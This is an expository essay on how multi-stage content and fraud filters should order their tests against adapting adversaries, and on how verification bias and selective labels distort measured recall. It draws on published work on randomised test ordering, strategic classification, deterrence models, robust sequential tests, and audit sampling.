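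In the earlier example, test A costs 1 and settles half of the items it receives, C costs 4 and settles 40%, and B costs 10 and settles 90%. The cheapest order is A, C, B, at 6.0 per item. Suppose C blocks bulk email by looking for a sign that senders can remove, and enough of them remove it that C settles only 10% of items. The two best orders now cost:

A, C, B: 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.45 × 10 = 7.5

A, B, C: 1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 6.2

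The costs are the same as when C settled mostly the same items as A, but this time the senders caused the change. A smaller change would also make the old order wrong, because B should run before C as soon as C settles less than 36% of items.

An operator who expects attackers to adapt to C could use the order A, B, C from the start. That order costs 6.2 per item whatever share C settles, because no test runs after C. The order A, C, B costs 6.0 per item if C settles 40% of items and 8.0 if it settles none. Starting with A, B, C therefore adds 0.2 per item at first but avoids an increase of up to 1.8 if attackers adapt.

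Attackers can shift a settling rate this far only if they send much of the traffic. For C's rate to fall by 30 percentage points, at least 30% of the items that reach it have to change. This could happen in email, where most messages are spam. A system like the one Babu and colleagues built would then detect the shift and reorder the tests. In card payments, fraud is too rare to affect settling rates visibly.

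The rule also leaves out the damage done by harmful items that the cascade misses. This doesn't matter when every order blocks the same items, but in some cascades the order affects which items are blocked, for example because items change between stages. On a million items, the order A, C, B takes 200,000 fewer units of work than A, B, C. If it also let through ten more harmful items, it would be worth using only if they did less than 20,000 units of damage each on average. Past averages may be a poor guide to this damage, because attackers choose what to send.

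### An adversary who wants to waste work

Condon and colleagues analysed a game in which an adversary tries to make the operator do unnecessary work on a single item. The operator either chooses one order of tests or assigns probabilities to several orders. The adversary knows these probabilities but not which order will be drawn, and secretly decides which tests would settle the item.

Multiplicative regret measures waste as the operator's total cost divided by the lowest cost that would have been enough. If tests costing 1 and 4 leave an item unsettled and a test costing 10 then settles it, the regret is 15/10 = 1.5. The adversary can maximize regret by letting exactly one test settle the item. If several tests could settle it, preventing all but the cheapest of them from doing so never lowers the regret. If none could, every order costs the same and the regret is 1.

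With n equally costly tests in a fixed order, the adversary can ensure that only the last test settles the item, so the regret is n. If the operator picks the order at random, the test that settles the item is equally likely to be in any position, so the expected regret is (n + 1)/2. For ten tests, that is 5.5 instead of 10. The operator doesn't need to include every possible order. With three tests, it is enough to choose among 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 with equal probability.

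Randomising the whole order is a mistake when the costs differ widely. In one of the paper's examples, two tests cost 2 each and the third costs 8. The only optimal strategy is to run the two cheap tests first, in random order, and the expensive one last. This gives an expected regret of 1.5, compared with 2 for the best fixed order. Running the expensive test first on an item that a cheap test would have settled would cost at least 10 instead of 2.

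Condon and colleagues also prove that sorting the tests by their own cost, cheapest first, never has more than twice the regret of the best random strategy. Suppose cheapest-first does worst when a test of cost c settles the item, and let S be the total cost of the tests up to and including that one. The regret is then S/c. An adversary can choose among these same tests with probabilities proportional to their squared costs. If Q is the sum of the squared costs, this forces an expected regret of at least

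(S² + Q)/(2Q)

on every possible strategy. No test in the group costs more than c, so Q is at most cS, and the expression is therefore more than S/(2c). This is half the regret of cheapest-first.

The guarantee applies to sorting by cost alone, not to the c/(1 − p) rule, which can put a higher-cost test before a lower-cost one. When C settles only 10% of items, the rule gives the order A, B, C. If an adversary then lets only C settle an item, the total cost is 15 instead of 4, a regret of 3.75. Sorting by cost gives A, C, B, with a regret of at most 1.5, and the best random strategy lowers that maximum only to 1.46.

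The paper also solves the game for two other measures, the extra cost above the minimum and the total cost. For the costs of A, B and C, its formulas give these worst cases:

| What the operator wants to keep low | Cheapest-first | Best random strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost as a multiple of the minimum | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| Extra cost above the minimum | 5 | 3.6 |
| Total cost | 15 | 11.4 |

To minimise the worst-case total work, the operator picks the first test at random, with probability proportional to the work each test takes, and then runs the others in a fixed rotation. B therefore runs first two-thirds of the time. On ordinary traffic with the original settling rates, this raises the average work per item from 6.0 to 9.9, so it would save work overall only if the adversary sent more than about 52% of all items.

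Condon and colleagues say that such a powerful adversary is "not well motivated" in practice, because real data seldom have worst-case properties. They were writing about databases, where usually nobody is trying to slow down a search. Content filters do have opponents, but few of them can both send most of the traffic and decide exactly which tests will settle each item.

Randomising the order also doesn't help with items that no stage settles early. If every stage escalates a piece of junk until it reaches a human reviewer, processing it takes the same total work in any order. Condon and colleagues exclude this case from their total-cost game because it leaves no ordering problem to solve.

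### An adversary who wants to get through

*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) studies the opposite problem, in which the operator cares about who passes and not about how much work the tests take. It builds on a model by Cohen and colleagues in which a subject has to pass two linear tests and can zig-zag, changing itself between the tests to pass them one at a time.

The operator can make the tests stricter than the true criteria and can run them simultaneously, in a fixed order or in a random order. If the order is random, the operator also decides whether to tell subjects, after the first test, which test it was. The operator's first priority is to admit no unqualified subjects, and the second is to admit as many qualified ones as possible. Subjects weigh the value of passing against the distance they have to move.

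A secret random order makes zig-zagging unreliable. In the earlier example, a subject who knew that test 1 came first could pass both tests by moving 1.25 in total, compared with 1.41 for meeting both at once. If either test is equally likely to come first, the shorter route works only half the time. A subject who values passing at 1.41 or more would do better to move the extra 0.16 and be certain of passing.

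Qiu and Shan prove that if subjects only fake their attributes, the best sequential procedure uses a fixed order with tests stricter than the true criteria, so a random order is no safer in that case. This procedure also does better than the best simultaneous one.

No procedure can keep out every unqualified subject unless its tests are stricter than the true criteria. Someone who falls just short of those criteria can always pass both tests with one small change, whatever the order. Stricter tests keep these subjects out but also reject some qualified ones. A fixed order gives qualified subjects a shorter route through the tests, so more of them pass.

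Qiu and Shan call this explanation oversimplified, because some pairs of tests are safe in a random order but not in a fixed one. Their proof therefore constructs two safe fixed-order procedures from any safe random-order procedure. They show that choosing between these two with a weighted coin toss admits, on average, at least as many qualified subjects as the random-order procedure. At least one of the two must do as well as their weighted average, so some fixed-order procedure is at least as good as the random-order one.

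They also correct a proof by Cohen and colleagues, who had concluded that the best way to tighten each test is to shift its boundary without changing the angle. This is true of simultaneous tests but not always of sequential ones, where tilting one boundary admits more qualified subjects for some populations. Shifting the boundaries still keeps out everyone who is unqualified, even where it isn't the best defence available.

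The advantage of a fixed order may not carry over to content filters, because it comes entirely from qualified subjects who alter themselves to pass. People who send harmless messages rarely change them to get through a filter. If they never did, the best tests would be the same under every procedure, and the same harmless items would pass in any order.

Operators of many content filters also have the opposite priority and tolerate some misses to avoid blocking harmless items. Qiu and Shan consider an operator who must admit every qualified subject and wants to admit as few unqualified ones as possible. For this operator, the best procedure depends in general on how the subjects' attributes are distributed, and they prove that a fixed order beats simultaneous testing only under an extra condition on that distribution.

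### Subjects who really improve

The results change if subjects can meet the criteria only by really improving, as when a company fixes a badly configured mail server so that its messages pass a sender check. Simultaneous tests set at the true criteria are then ideal, because everyone who passes was already qualified or has become so. Stricter tests would only discourage some subjects from improving.

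A random order can do equally well if each test is equally likely to come first, the operator keeps the order secret, and the boundaries of the two criteria meet at an angle of at least 30 degrees. Under these conditions, subjects prefer to meet both criteria at once. With a fixed order and an angle below 90 degrees, some subjects would improve enough to pass the first test, then undo that improvement to pass the second. Below 30 degrees, a fixed or a random order can be the better sequential procedure, depending on the population.

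These results require the operator to keep the order secret. Qiu and Shan prove that if the operator reveals which test came first, a random order is never better than the best fixed one, whether subjects fake or improve. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) similarly distinguishes models in which subjects see the operator's random choice before they respond from models in which they don't. An operator who randomises the order therefore also has to hide clues to it, such as the response times of different stages.

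Qiu and Shan's preference for a fixed order against faking is compatible with Condon and colleagues' preference for a random one, because their models have different goals. In Condon and colleagues' model, the item stays the same and gets the same verdict in any order, so only the operator's work matters. Qiu and Shan consider only the verdicts, in a model where testing takes no work and the subject changes between tests. A random order disrupts the opponent's plans in both models. But in Qiu and Shan's, the stricter tests already stop every unqualified subject, so randomizing would disrupt only the plans of qualified ones.

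### An adversary who decides whether to try

Some attackers don't try if they are likely enough to be caught. *Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) compared two ways of choosing a fraud detector's sensitivity. A firm that uses decision theory estimates how common fraud is and chooses the setting with the lowest expected cost at that level of fraud. A firm that uses game theory also considers how the setting will change the amount of fraud.

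van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, set out the model in detail. It amounts to a two-stage cascade in which software flags suspicious cases and investigators check them. A fraudster gains a fixed amount and pays a penalty if an investigation uncovers the fraud. If the firm investigates every flagged case and nothing else, the chance of being caught equals the software's recall. The lowest recall that makes fraud not worthwhile is therefore

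recall = gain/penalty

If the gain is 100 and the penalty is 400, a recall of 25% is enough to deter fraud. A firm that treats the level of fraud as fixed might choose a recall of 60% and pay to investigate many extra false alarms without deterring anyone else. Or it might choose 20%, which would make fraud worthwhile for everyone.

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan found that firms usually have lower costs when they set a detector's sensitivity with game theory, because decision theory often sets it too high or too low. But when the firm and the fraudster choose at the same time and both methods give similar settings, decision theory costs the same or less. It also needs only an estimate of how common fraud is, which is much easier to obtain than the gains and penalties that fraudsters expect.

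van Binsbergen and Marx argue that the choice between the two theories matters less than this suggests. If the firm sets its detector first and the fraudster has a single best response to each setting, ordinary decision analysis gives the same answer, provided that the analyst includes this response. They also correct the original paper's reasoning about the equilibrium. At the firm's best setting, the fraudster would do equally well by committing fraud or not, and chooses not to.

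Moving first can help the operator. In a standard example discussed by van Binsbergen and Marx, a firm decides whether to inspect a worker while the worker decides whether to shirk. If the firm always inspected, the worker would never shirk, and inspecting would waste money. So when the two choose simultaneously, both must randomise, and some shirking continues. But if the firm commits in advance to inspecting slightly more often than the break-even rate, the worker never shirks.

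Deterrence requires a penalty larger than the gain. A spammer who uses hijacked computers loses almost nothing when a filter blocks a message, so even perfect recall might not deter them. These models are better suited to payment fraud, where an investigation can lead to a closed account or a prosecution.

### Screening with errors and queues

Song and Zhuang (2015), in *Two-stage security screening strategies in the face of strategic applicants*, added screening errors and waiting times to this kind of model. The first stage labels some applicants as good or bad, and the second stage checks a share of each group. Only the second stage can reject anyone. A hostile applicant's chance of being caught is

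s × (m₁g + (1 − m₁)b) × (1 − m₂)

where s is the share of applicants that the first stage screens, g and b are the shares of "good" and "bad" applicants that the second stage screens, and m₁ and m₂ are the two stages' miss rates. Hostile applicants stay away if this chance is at least

reward/(reward + penalty)

which is 50% if the reward for getting through equals the penalty for being caught.

Small changes in screening can have a large effect near this threshold. In the paper's numerical example, both stages miss 5% of hostile applicants. Suppose the second stage checks 50% of those labelled good and 90% of those labelled bad. If the first stage screens 60% of applicants, the chance of being caught is 50.2% and no hostile applicant applies. If it screens 59%, the chance is 49.3% and all of them apply. The change is abrupt because every hostile applicant in the model faces the same reward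 and penalty. In practice these would vary, so the number of attackers would probably fall more gradually.

More screening also makes harmless applicants wait longer, so some stop applying. Song and Zhuang use a standard formula in which the average time at a stage is 1 divided by the difference between its capacity and the arrival rate. If a stage can process 50 people an hour, the average is 6 minutes with 40 arrivals an hour and 12 minutes with 45. Deterring hostile applicants therefore also shortens the wait for everyone else.

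In the paper's baseline simulations, two stages served the operator much better than one when admitting a hostile applicant did moderate damage. When the damage was high, it helped to screen applicants labelled good and bad at different rates in the second stage. The abstract recommends giving most of the second stage's capacity to applicants labelled bad, which is inconsistent with the simulations, where at least 80% goes to those labelled good.

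Song and Zhuang (2017), in *N-stage Security Screening Strategies in the Face of Strategic Applicants*, extended the model to any number of stages, each of which can pass or reject an applicant. The operator chooses both the number of stages and how much to screen at each one.

In all these models, attackers care about their overall chance of being caught. If the tests catch the same items in any order, every order deters attackers equally well. The operator can then keep the cheapest order, but deciding how sensitive to make the tests is harder.

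### Filters that anticipate disguises

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) designed a spam filter that accounts for how the spammer will respond to it. They began with an ordinary naive Bayes filter and a simulated spammer who knew exactly how it worked. The spammer made the least costly changes that would get each message through, unless these cost more than getting the message through was worth. The spammer could add up to 20 words to a message in one experiment and replace up to 20 words with synonyms in another.

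The new filter reverses this calculation. For each message it receives, it estimates how likely the spammer was to have produced that message by disguising some other spam, and adds this to the probability that the message is spam. The researchers tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones:

| Spam messages | Filter | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
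| Not disguised | Original | 94 | 2 |
| Words added | Original | 481 | 2 |
| Words added | New | 93 | 0 |
| Synonyms used | Original | 408 | 2 |
| Synonyms used | New | 164 | 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past the original filter, but the new filter missed no more of this disguised spam than the original had missed of ordinary spam. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages. Spam was seldom undisguised in the experiment, so a message that looked like ordinary spam was more likely to be legitimate than before.

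These results depend on the spammer responding to the original filter exactly as the new one assumes. The researchers also ran a simplified version in which both sides kept adapting. When the spammer could only add words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that helped the spammer in one round became suspicious in the next, so the spammer stopped using them, and they became useful again.

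In the theory, each feature can also have a measurement cost, so a filter can skip features that aren't worth measuring. This closely resembles choosing which tests to run in a cascade. But email features have almost no measurement cost, and Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not test this part of the theory.

An operator could still apply the same idea by sorting the tests by the settling rates expected after attackers respond. In the example with A, B and C, the operator would use 10% for C instead of 40% and start with the order A, B, C. However, it is difficult to predict the 10% before attackers respond.

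### Limiting the influence of one observation

An adversary may also be able to corrupt some of the evidence a test uses. Wald's sequential test multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive observations. Huber (1965) pointed out in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* that one extreme ratio can outweigh all the others. In the port-scan example, three failed connections raise the ratio to 64. If the next observation were 10,000 times as likely to come from a harmless computer as from a scanner, the ratio would fall to 0.0064, below the lower threshold of 1/99, and the test would immediately clear the computer.

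Huber's solution is to limit each ratio to a fixed range before multiplying. He proved that, with suitable limits, this gives the best worst-case protection when a small share of the observations, ε, could come from any source. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) explains how to calculate the limits from ε. If ε is too large, corrupted data from a harmless source can look exactly like corrupted data from a harmful one, and no test can separate them. For the port-scan probabilities, this happens once ε reaches 30%.

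If ε is 10%, the limits for the port-scan test are 2.57 and 1/2.57. Each failure then multiplies the ratio by 2.57 instead of 4, so the test flags a computer once its failures exceed its successes by five instead of four. Suppose someone corrupts 10% of a harmless computer's connections so that they all fail, which lowers its success rate from 80% to 72%. Wald's test would flag it 2.2% of the time and Huber's version 0.9%, which is within the original 1% target. But Huber's version needs about a quarter more observations on average to clear an ordinary harmless computer.

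Huber didn't explain how to set the thresholds for a chosen false positive rate. Saha and Ramdas show how in their version of the test, and its false positive guarantee holds even if the adversary chooses each corruption after seeing the earlier data. However, their test can flag a source or keep observing it but never clears it, so it would be better suited to monitoring accounts than to an early stage that has to release most items quickly.

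Both guarantees assume that the adversary can corrupt only a limited amount of the evidence, but an attacker usually controls everything about their own item. The method is probably more useful for evidence that comes from many people, such as user reports about a sender, if the attacker can fake only a few of the reports.

### Choosing an order for a particular adversary

The best response depends on what the adversary is trying to do and what the operator most wants to avoid:

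| What the adversary does | What the operator wants | Best response in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses which test settles an item, to waste work | Low worst-case cost | A random order, weighted by the tests' costs |
| Fakes attributes between tests | No unqualified subjects admitted | A fixed order with stricter tests |
| Attacks only if it is worthwhile | Low total damage and screening costs | Enough screening to deter attacks, in any order that catches the same items |
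| Disguises items to suit a known filter | Few errors after the disguise | A filter that anticipates the disguise |
| Corrupts a small share of the evidence | Low worst-case error rates | A limit on the weight of each observation |

None of these models includes both the cost of running the tests and an adversary who changes items between them. An operator facing both could limit randomisation to orders that cost nearly the same. With the original settling rates, using A, C, B for half of the items and A, B, C for the rest costs 6.1 per item, less than 2% above the minimum. An attacker who wanted to change an item between B and C then could not be sure which came first. If C's settling rate fell to 10%, the same mixture would cost 6.85, about 10% more than always using A, B, C.

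## Why measured performance misleads when early stages decide what gets checked

Operators have to notice that attackers have adapted before they can respond. But the cascade's statistics mostly describe items that early stages escalated. When attackers get more items past stage one without being escalated, those items are missing from the statistics operators would use to detect the change.

### How recall can seem to rise while it falls

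In the cascade with a million items, stage two blocks 760 of the 800 harmful items it receives. Suppose attackers then learn to disguise their items from stage one, so that it escalates only 400 of them and stage two blocks 384:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful items escalated | 800 | 400 |
| Harmful items blocked | 760 | 384 |
| Stage two's recall | 95% | 96% |
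| The whole cascade's recall | 76% | 38.4% |

An operator who reports stage two's recall would see a slight improvement, even though the number of harmful items getting through has risen from 240 to 616. The number of blocked items would fall by half, which could easily look like good news, because the original cascade would also have blocked about 380 items if attackers had sent half as many.

Stage one's figures are even less informative. If the operator checks only escalated items, stage one will have escalated every harmful item on record. Stage one's recall therefore appears to be 100% before and after the attackers adapt.

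Medical researchers call this error verification bias, a name that goes back to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. It arises when researchers check the true status of only or mainly the items that a first test flagged. In medicine, the check is often an invasive procedure such as a biopsy, which doctors seldom perform on patients who test negative.

Alonzo (2014) gives an example in *Verification Bias* with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease. The test catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 healthy patients. If doctors check everyone who tests positive but only 10% of those who test negative, they confirm all 80 cases the test caught but find only 2 of the 20 it missed. The test's recall appears to be 80/82, or 98%, instead of 80%. Its false positive rate appears to be 53% instead of 10%, because the doctors check all 90 false positives but only 81 of the 810 healthy patients who tested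 negative.

This bias doesn't affect precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. In Alonzo's example, precision is 47% whether doctors check all the patients or only some, because it depends only on patients who tested positive. An operator can therefore measure precision accurately while knowing almost nothing about recall.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

A related problem arises when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them, so the records can't show whether jailed defendants would have returned.

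Verification bias is easier to fix than selective labels, because someone could still check the unexamined cases. With selective labels, the missing outcome may never happen. An operator who keeps copies of cleared emails can examine them later, but if a payment system refuses a payment, the cardholder has no charge to dispute.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. The company wanted to test a model on loan officers' past decisions. If an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right, but if the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record. Such data give only a range for the model's performance, and the range widens with the share of cases that the officers refused and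 the model would have approved.

An operator who uses old logs to test a replacement for stage one faces a similar problem. Suppose the replacement would escalate 900 of the 1,000 harmful items, compared with 800 for the current stage. The logs contain 760 items that stage two confirmed as harmful. The current stage escalated all of them, so it scores 100%. If the replacement would have escalated 722 of those 760, it scores 95% and looks worse than the current stage.

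Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. According to D'Amour, it compares the model with the most lenient decision-maker, for whom the records contain the most outcomes. A cascade usually applies the same threshold to everyone, so it has no equivalent of a lenient judge. The operator could create one by lowering stage one's threshold for a random share of traffic.

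Another approach is to fill in missing outcomes where experts always agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) does this on the assumption that consistent experts are usually right. This would be risky for a content filter, because an attacker who has found a reliable disguise gets the same wrong answer from stage one every time, and the method would record those items as harmless.

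### Correcting the estimate

Begg and Greenes also showed how to correct for verification bias. Let n₁ be the number of items that a test flags and n₀ the number that it clears. Let h₁ and h₀ be the harmful shares among the items that someone has checked in each group. The corrected recall is

h₁n₁ / (h₁n₁ + h₀n₀)

The formula scales up the checked items in each group to the size of the whole group. Suppose the operator in the running example checks all 50,000 escalated items and a random 9,500 of the 950,000 cleared ones, and finds 800 harmful items among the escalated and 2 among the cleared. The sample covers 1% of the cleared items, so the 2 scale up to 200, and stage one's recall is 800/1,000, or 80%. Multiplying this by stage two's recall of 95% gives the cascade's true recall of 76%.

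The correction can be large. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, who had an ultrasound test for heart disease. Doctors checked the result for 62.5% of the patients who tested positive but only 6.9% of those who tested negative. The test's recall was 74.1% among patients whose results were checked, but 24.0% after correction.

The formula assumes that the decision to check an item depends only on recorded data, which here means the test result. This may not have been true of the heart patients. Doctors checked 28 patients who had tested negative and found disease in 15 of them. If they chose these patients because of worrying symptoms that the study didn't record, the other negative patients were probably healthier, which would make the recall estimate of 24.0% too low. Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, recall could be anywhere from about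 10% to 83%.

Operators of content filters can easily break the same assumption, for example by checking cleared items only when users complain. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 such items and finds that 50 are harmful. If the operator treats them as typical of all 950,000 cleared items, the estimate is 47,500 misses instead of 200. The formula would then give stage one a recall of less than 2%, when its actual recall is 80%.

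In a longer cascade, whether anyone checks an item can depend on the results of several stages. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening tests* describes a version of the formula for this situation, which covers up to three screening tests and makes the same assumption about recorded data.

### Random audits and weighting

In a random audit, the operator sends a random sample of cleared items for full examination. Because the selection is random, no hidden factor can influence which items are checked.

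The operator can sample suspicious items more heavily and still get an unbiased estimate of the total by using inverse probability weighting. This method counts each checked item as 1 divided by its probability of being sampled, so an item with a 1% chance counts as 100 items.

Suppose 50,000 of the cleared items scored just below stage one's threshold, and that these contain 150 of the 200 misses. The other 900,000 contain 50. An operator who can afford 9,500 checks might divide them like this:

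| | Borderline items | Other cleared items |
|---|---|---|
| Items cleared | 50,000 | 900,000 |
| Items checked | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Weight of each checked item | 10 | 200 |
| Misses found on average | 15 | 0.25 |
| Estimated misses on average | 150 | 50 |

This audit finds about 15 misses, compared with 2 in a uniform sample, which gives the operator many more examples to learn from. The estimated total improves much less, and its standard deviation falls from about 141 to 106. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring items, where finding a single miss adds 200 to the estimate.

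Attackers can also reduce the benefit of weighted sampling by disguising their items so that they get very low scores, which moves the misses into the group that the operator checks least. The weighted estimate remains unbiased but becomes less precise than an estimate from a uniform sample. Every group needs some chance of being sampled, because no weight can make up for items that nobody checks.

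An operator who didn't choose the sampling probabilities has to estimate them. Alonzo recommends a doubly robust method, which combines a model of which cases get checked with a model of which cases have the disease. With large samples, it is accurate if either model is right. An audit with known sampling probabilities doesn't need the first model.

### When one miss changes the result

Even a correct formula gives unstable answers when an audit finds very few misses. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate this with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. The scan is normal for 400, of whom 40 have a biopsy. The corrected recall depends heavily on how many of these 40 have cancer:

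| Misses found in 40 biopsies | Corrected recall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

Cronin and Vickers found a real case in a 2004 study that evaluated a cervical cancer test in 435 participants. The study reported a corrected recall of 100% because none of the checked patients with a negative result had the disease. If one of them had, the corrected recall would have fallen to 70%.

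They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 patients in which 10% had their true disease status checked. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a test scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 patients that checked all of them would have been about as precise.

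The corrected estimates in these simulations were close to the truth on average. The correction removes most of the bias, but it can't make up for information that the checks didn't collect. This is a particular problem for content filters, because a good early stage leaves very few misses to find.

### How many audits it takes

With 200 harmful items among 950,000 cleared ones, a reviewer sampling at random has to examine an average of 4,750 items to find one miss. At a minute per item, that takes about 79 hours.

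An operator who audits only 950 items, or 0.1%, has about an 82% chance of finding nothing. This result would be consistent with a very wide range of miss rates. If a share q of cleared items is harmful, the probability of finding none in n audits is approximately

(1 − q)ⁿ

The largest q that leaves a 5% chance of finding no harmful items is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For an audit of 950 items, that is about 0.3%, or 3,000 misses, so the audit can't rule out a cascade recall as low as 20% (760 out of 3,800). After the attackers in the example adapted, stage one cleared 600 harmful items instead of 200, and more than half of 950-item audits would still find none of them.

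A precise estimate takes far more work. To estimate the number of misses in one day's traffic to within 20%, with 95% confidence, the operator would have to audit about 308,000 items, almost a third of everything stage one cleared. Averaging over 30 days would reduce this to about 15,000 audits a day, but that still exceeds stage two's spare capacity of 10,000 items a day in the earlier example. A monthly average could also hide a change that happened halfway through the month.

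The auditors also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly label 0.1% of harmless items as harmful, they add about 950 false misses to the estimated total, nearly five times the number of real ones. Reviewing every item the auditors flag a second time would remove most of these errors and take little extra time. Finding harmful items that the auditors wrongly pass is harder, because the second reviewers would have to examine the whole sample again.

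### An audit of a web page filter

Canali and colleagues built a fast filter for malicious pages that always sends a small random share of the pages it judges benign to Wepawet, the slower analysis system behind it. This audit is meant to find systematic misses so that the filter's features and models can be updated.

In the 60-day test, Wepawet also analyzed a random 1% of the pages the filter had discarded and found 3 malicious pages among 162,315. The sample gave Wepawet only about 6% more pages to analyze, so the filter still saved most of the work.

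Scaling up the 3 pages gives an estimate of 300 misses in 60 days. Wepawet confirmed an average of 1,968 malicious pages a day over the same period, or about 118,000, so the filter missed roughly 0.25% of the malicious pages. The 95% range is wide because the audit found so few misses. It runs from about 60 to 880 misses, or 0.05% to 0.74%.

The filter's measured miss rates on two sets of labelled pages were 0.54% and 0.77%. The audit's range includes the first and extends almost to the second, so the three results agree fairly well even though the pages came from different sources. This agreement is good evidence that the filter missed few of the attacks that Wepawet could recognise.

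The audit couldn't measure what Wepawet missed. If a cloaked page showed a harmless version to both systems, the audit would count it as correctly cleared. Any audit that uses the cascade's last stage as the standard of truth has this limitation.

### How Google sampled advertisements

*Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes a more elaborate audit of Google's filter for harmful ads, such as those for counterfeit goods or phishing sites. Models blocked or allowed an ad if they were confident enough, and trained experts reviewed some of the rest. Google had tried cheaper crowdsourced reviewers, but their labels weren't good enough.

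Google used the same expert labels to settle difficult cases, train models, spot new tactics and measure the system's accuracy. A uniform sample of advertisements would have suited measuring accuracy, but the experts would have wasted most of their time on harmless ones.

Google therefore divided the advertisements in each language into new ones, recently blocked ones and all others, and then into bins by their estimated probability of being harmful. The experts reviewed some advertisements from every bin. Reviewing the high-probability bins helped them catch harmful advertisements that the automated models hadn't blocked, while the middle bins provided useful training examples. Google removed the sampling bias when it calculated accuracy.

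Within each bin, the system used priority sampling, which favours advertisements with many views. This method divides each advertisement's number of views by a separate random number between 0 and 1 to get its priority, then selects the advertisements with the highest priorities. An advertisement with 10,000 views always has a priority of at least 10,000, while one with 100 views needs a random number of 0.01 or less to reach 10,000. A rarely seen advertisement that is selected receives extra weight because it also represents similar ones that weren't.

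This approach increased the impact of the experts' work by 50% compared with taking a separate sample for each purpose. It also made unbiased accuracy figures available about ten times sooner at no extra cost. The paper doesn't give the system's overall miss rate, and its graphs of precision and recall use rescaled values to protect sensitive data.

Google also had senior experts re-rate a sample of each reviewer's decisions, and a separate group of senior experts checked those results. It regularly asked large numbers of ordinary users for their opinions too, in case its experts had developed an unusual view of what was harmful. Sculley and colleagues report that the users consistently agreed with the experts.

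### Fraud labels that come from alerts

Investigators in payment systems can seldom spare time for random audits, because every random check would leave some high-risk payment unexamined. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that investigators have to concentrate on the most suspicious payments and would ignore requests to check ordinary ones just to collect information.

Their study used more than 75 million online card payments, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed investigators could check 100 cards a day. The investigators' labels arrived quickly but covered only cards the system had flagged. In the main experiments, labels for all other payments arrived a week later.

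Those delayed labels depend on cardholders. If nobody disputes a payment within a certain time, the system records it as genuine, so undetected fraud enters the training data with the wrong label.

The researchers trained one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed ones, and averaged their scores. They compared this with several alternatives, including an ideal classifier that had immediate, correct labels for every recent payment. The results for the larger of their two datasets, from 2014 and 2015, were:

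| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | AUC over all payments |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' and delayed, two classifiers | 37 | 0.94 |
| Investigators' only | 32 | 0.87 |
| All recent payments (ideal) | 30 | 0.96 |
| Investigators' and delayed, one classifier | 25 | 0.91 |
| Delayed only | 25 | 0.94 |

Training two separate classifiers gave investigators the most useful alerts. The classifier trained only on investigators' labels also found more fraudulent cards than the ideal one, but it was by far the worst at ranking all payments. Judging it only by its alerts would hide this weakness, since investigators never see the payments it ranks too low.

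The number of fraudulent cards per 100 checked is also a poor guide to changes in recall, because it rises when fraud becomes more common. All the classifiers in the study scored highest on this measure in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards. An operator might mistake such a peak for an improvement in the filter when it was caused by an increase in attacks.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to correct the investigators' labels with inverse probability weighting. This reduced the number of fraudulent cards found from 32 to 26 per 100. They think it failed because the riskiest payments, which matter most for alerts, are the most likely to be checked and therefore get the lowest weights. When they instead labelled a random selection of payments over €500, weighting did improve the classifier.

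This failure shows that an operator can't collect labels only from alerts and rely on weighting to make them representative. Weighting may still be useful for audits, because the researchers were training a classifier to rank the riskiest payments, while an audit tries to estimate a total.

### Two figures that platforms publish

Social media companies publish both measurements of what their filters caught and estimates of what those filters missed. The proactive rate in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* is the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before users reported it. The report also includes prevalence, an estimate of how common violating content still is on the platform, based on samples that reviewers label.

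The proactive rate leaves out everything that neither Meta nor its users caught. In the running example, suppose users report 40 of the 240 harmful items that get through, and the operator removes those 40. The proactive rate is 760/800, or 95%. After the attackers adapt, suppose the new disguises also fool most users, who report only 16 of the 616 items that now get through. The proactive rate rises to 384/400, or 96%, while the number of harmful items left on the platform triples from 200 to 600. A random sample of what remains would show prevalence rising from about 0.02% to 0.06%.

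Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Meta therefore relied on users for only a small part of its removals, but the share of all scam advertisements it removed can't be calculated from these figures because they leave out the ones it missed.

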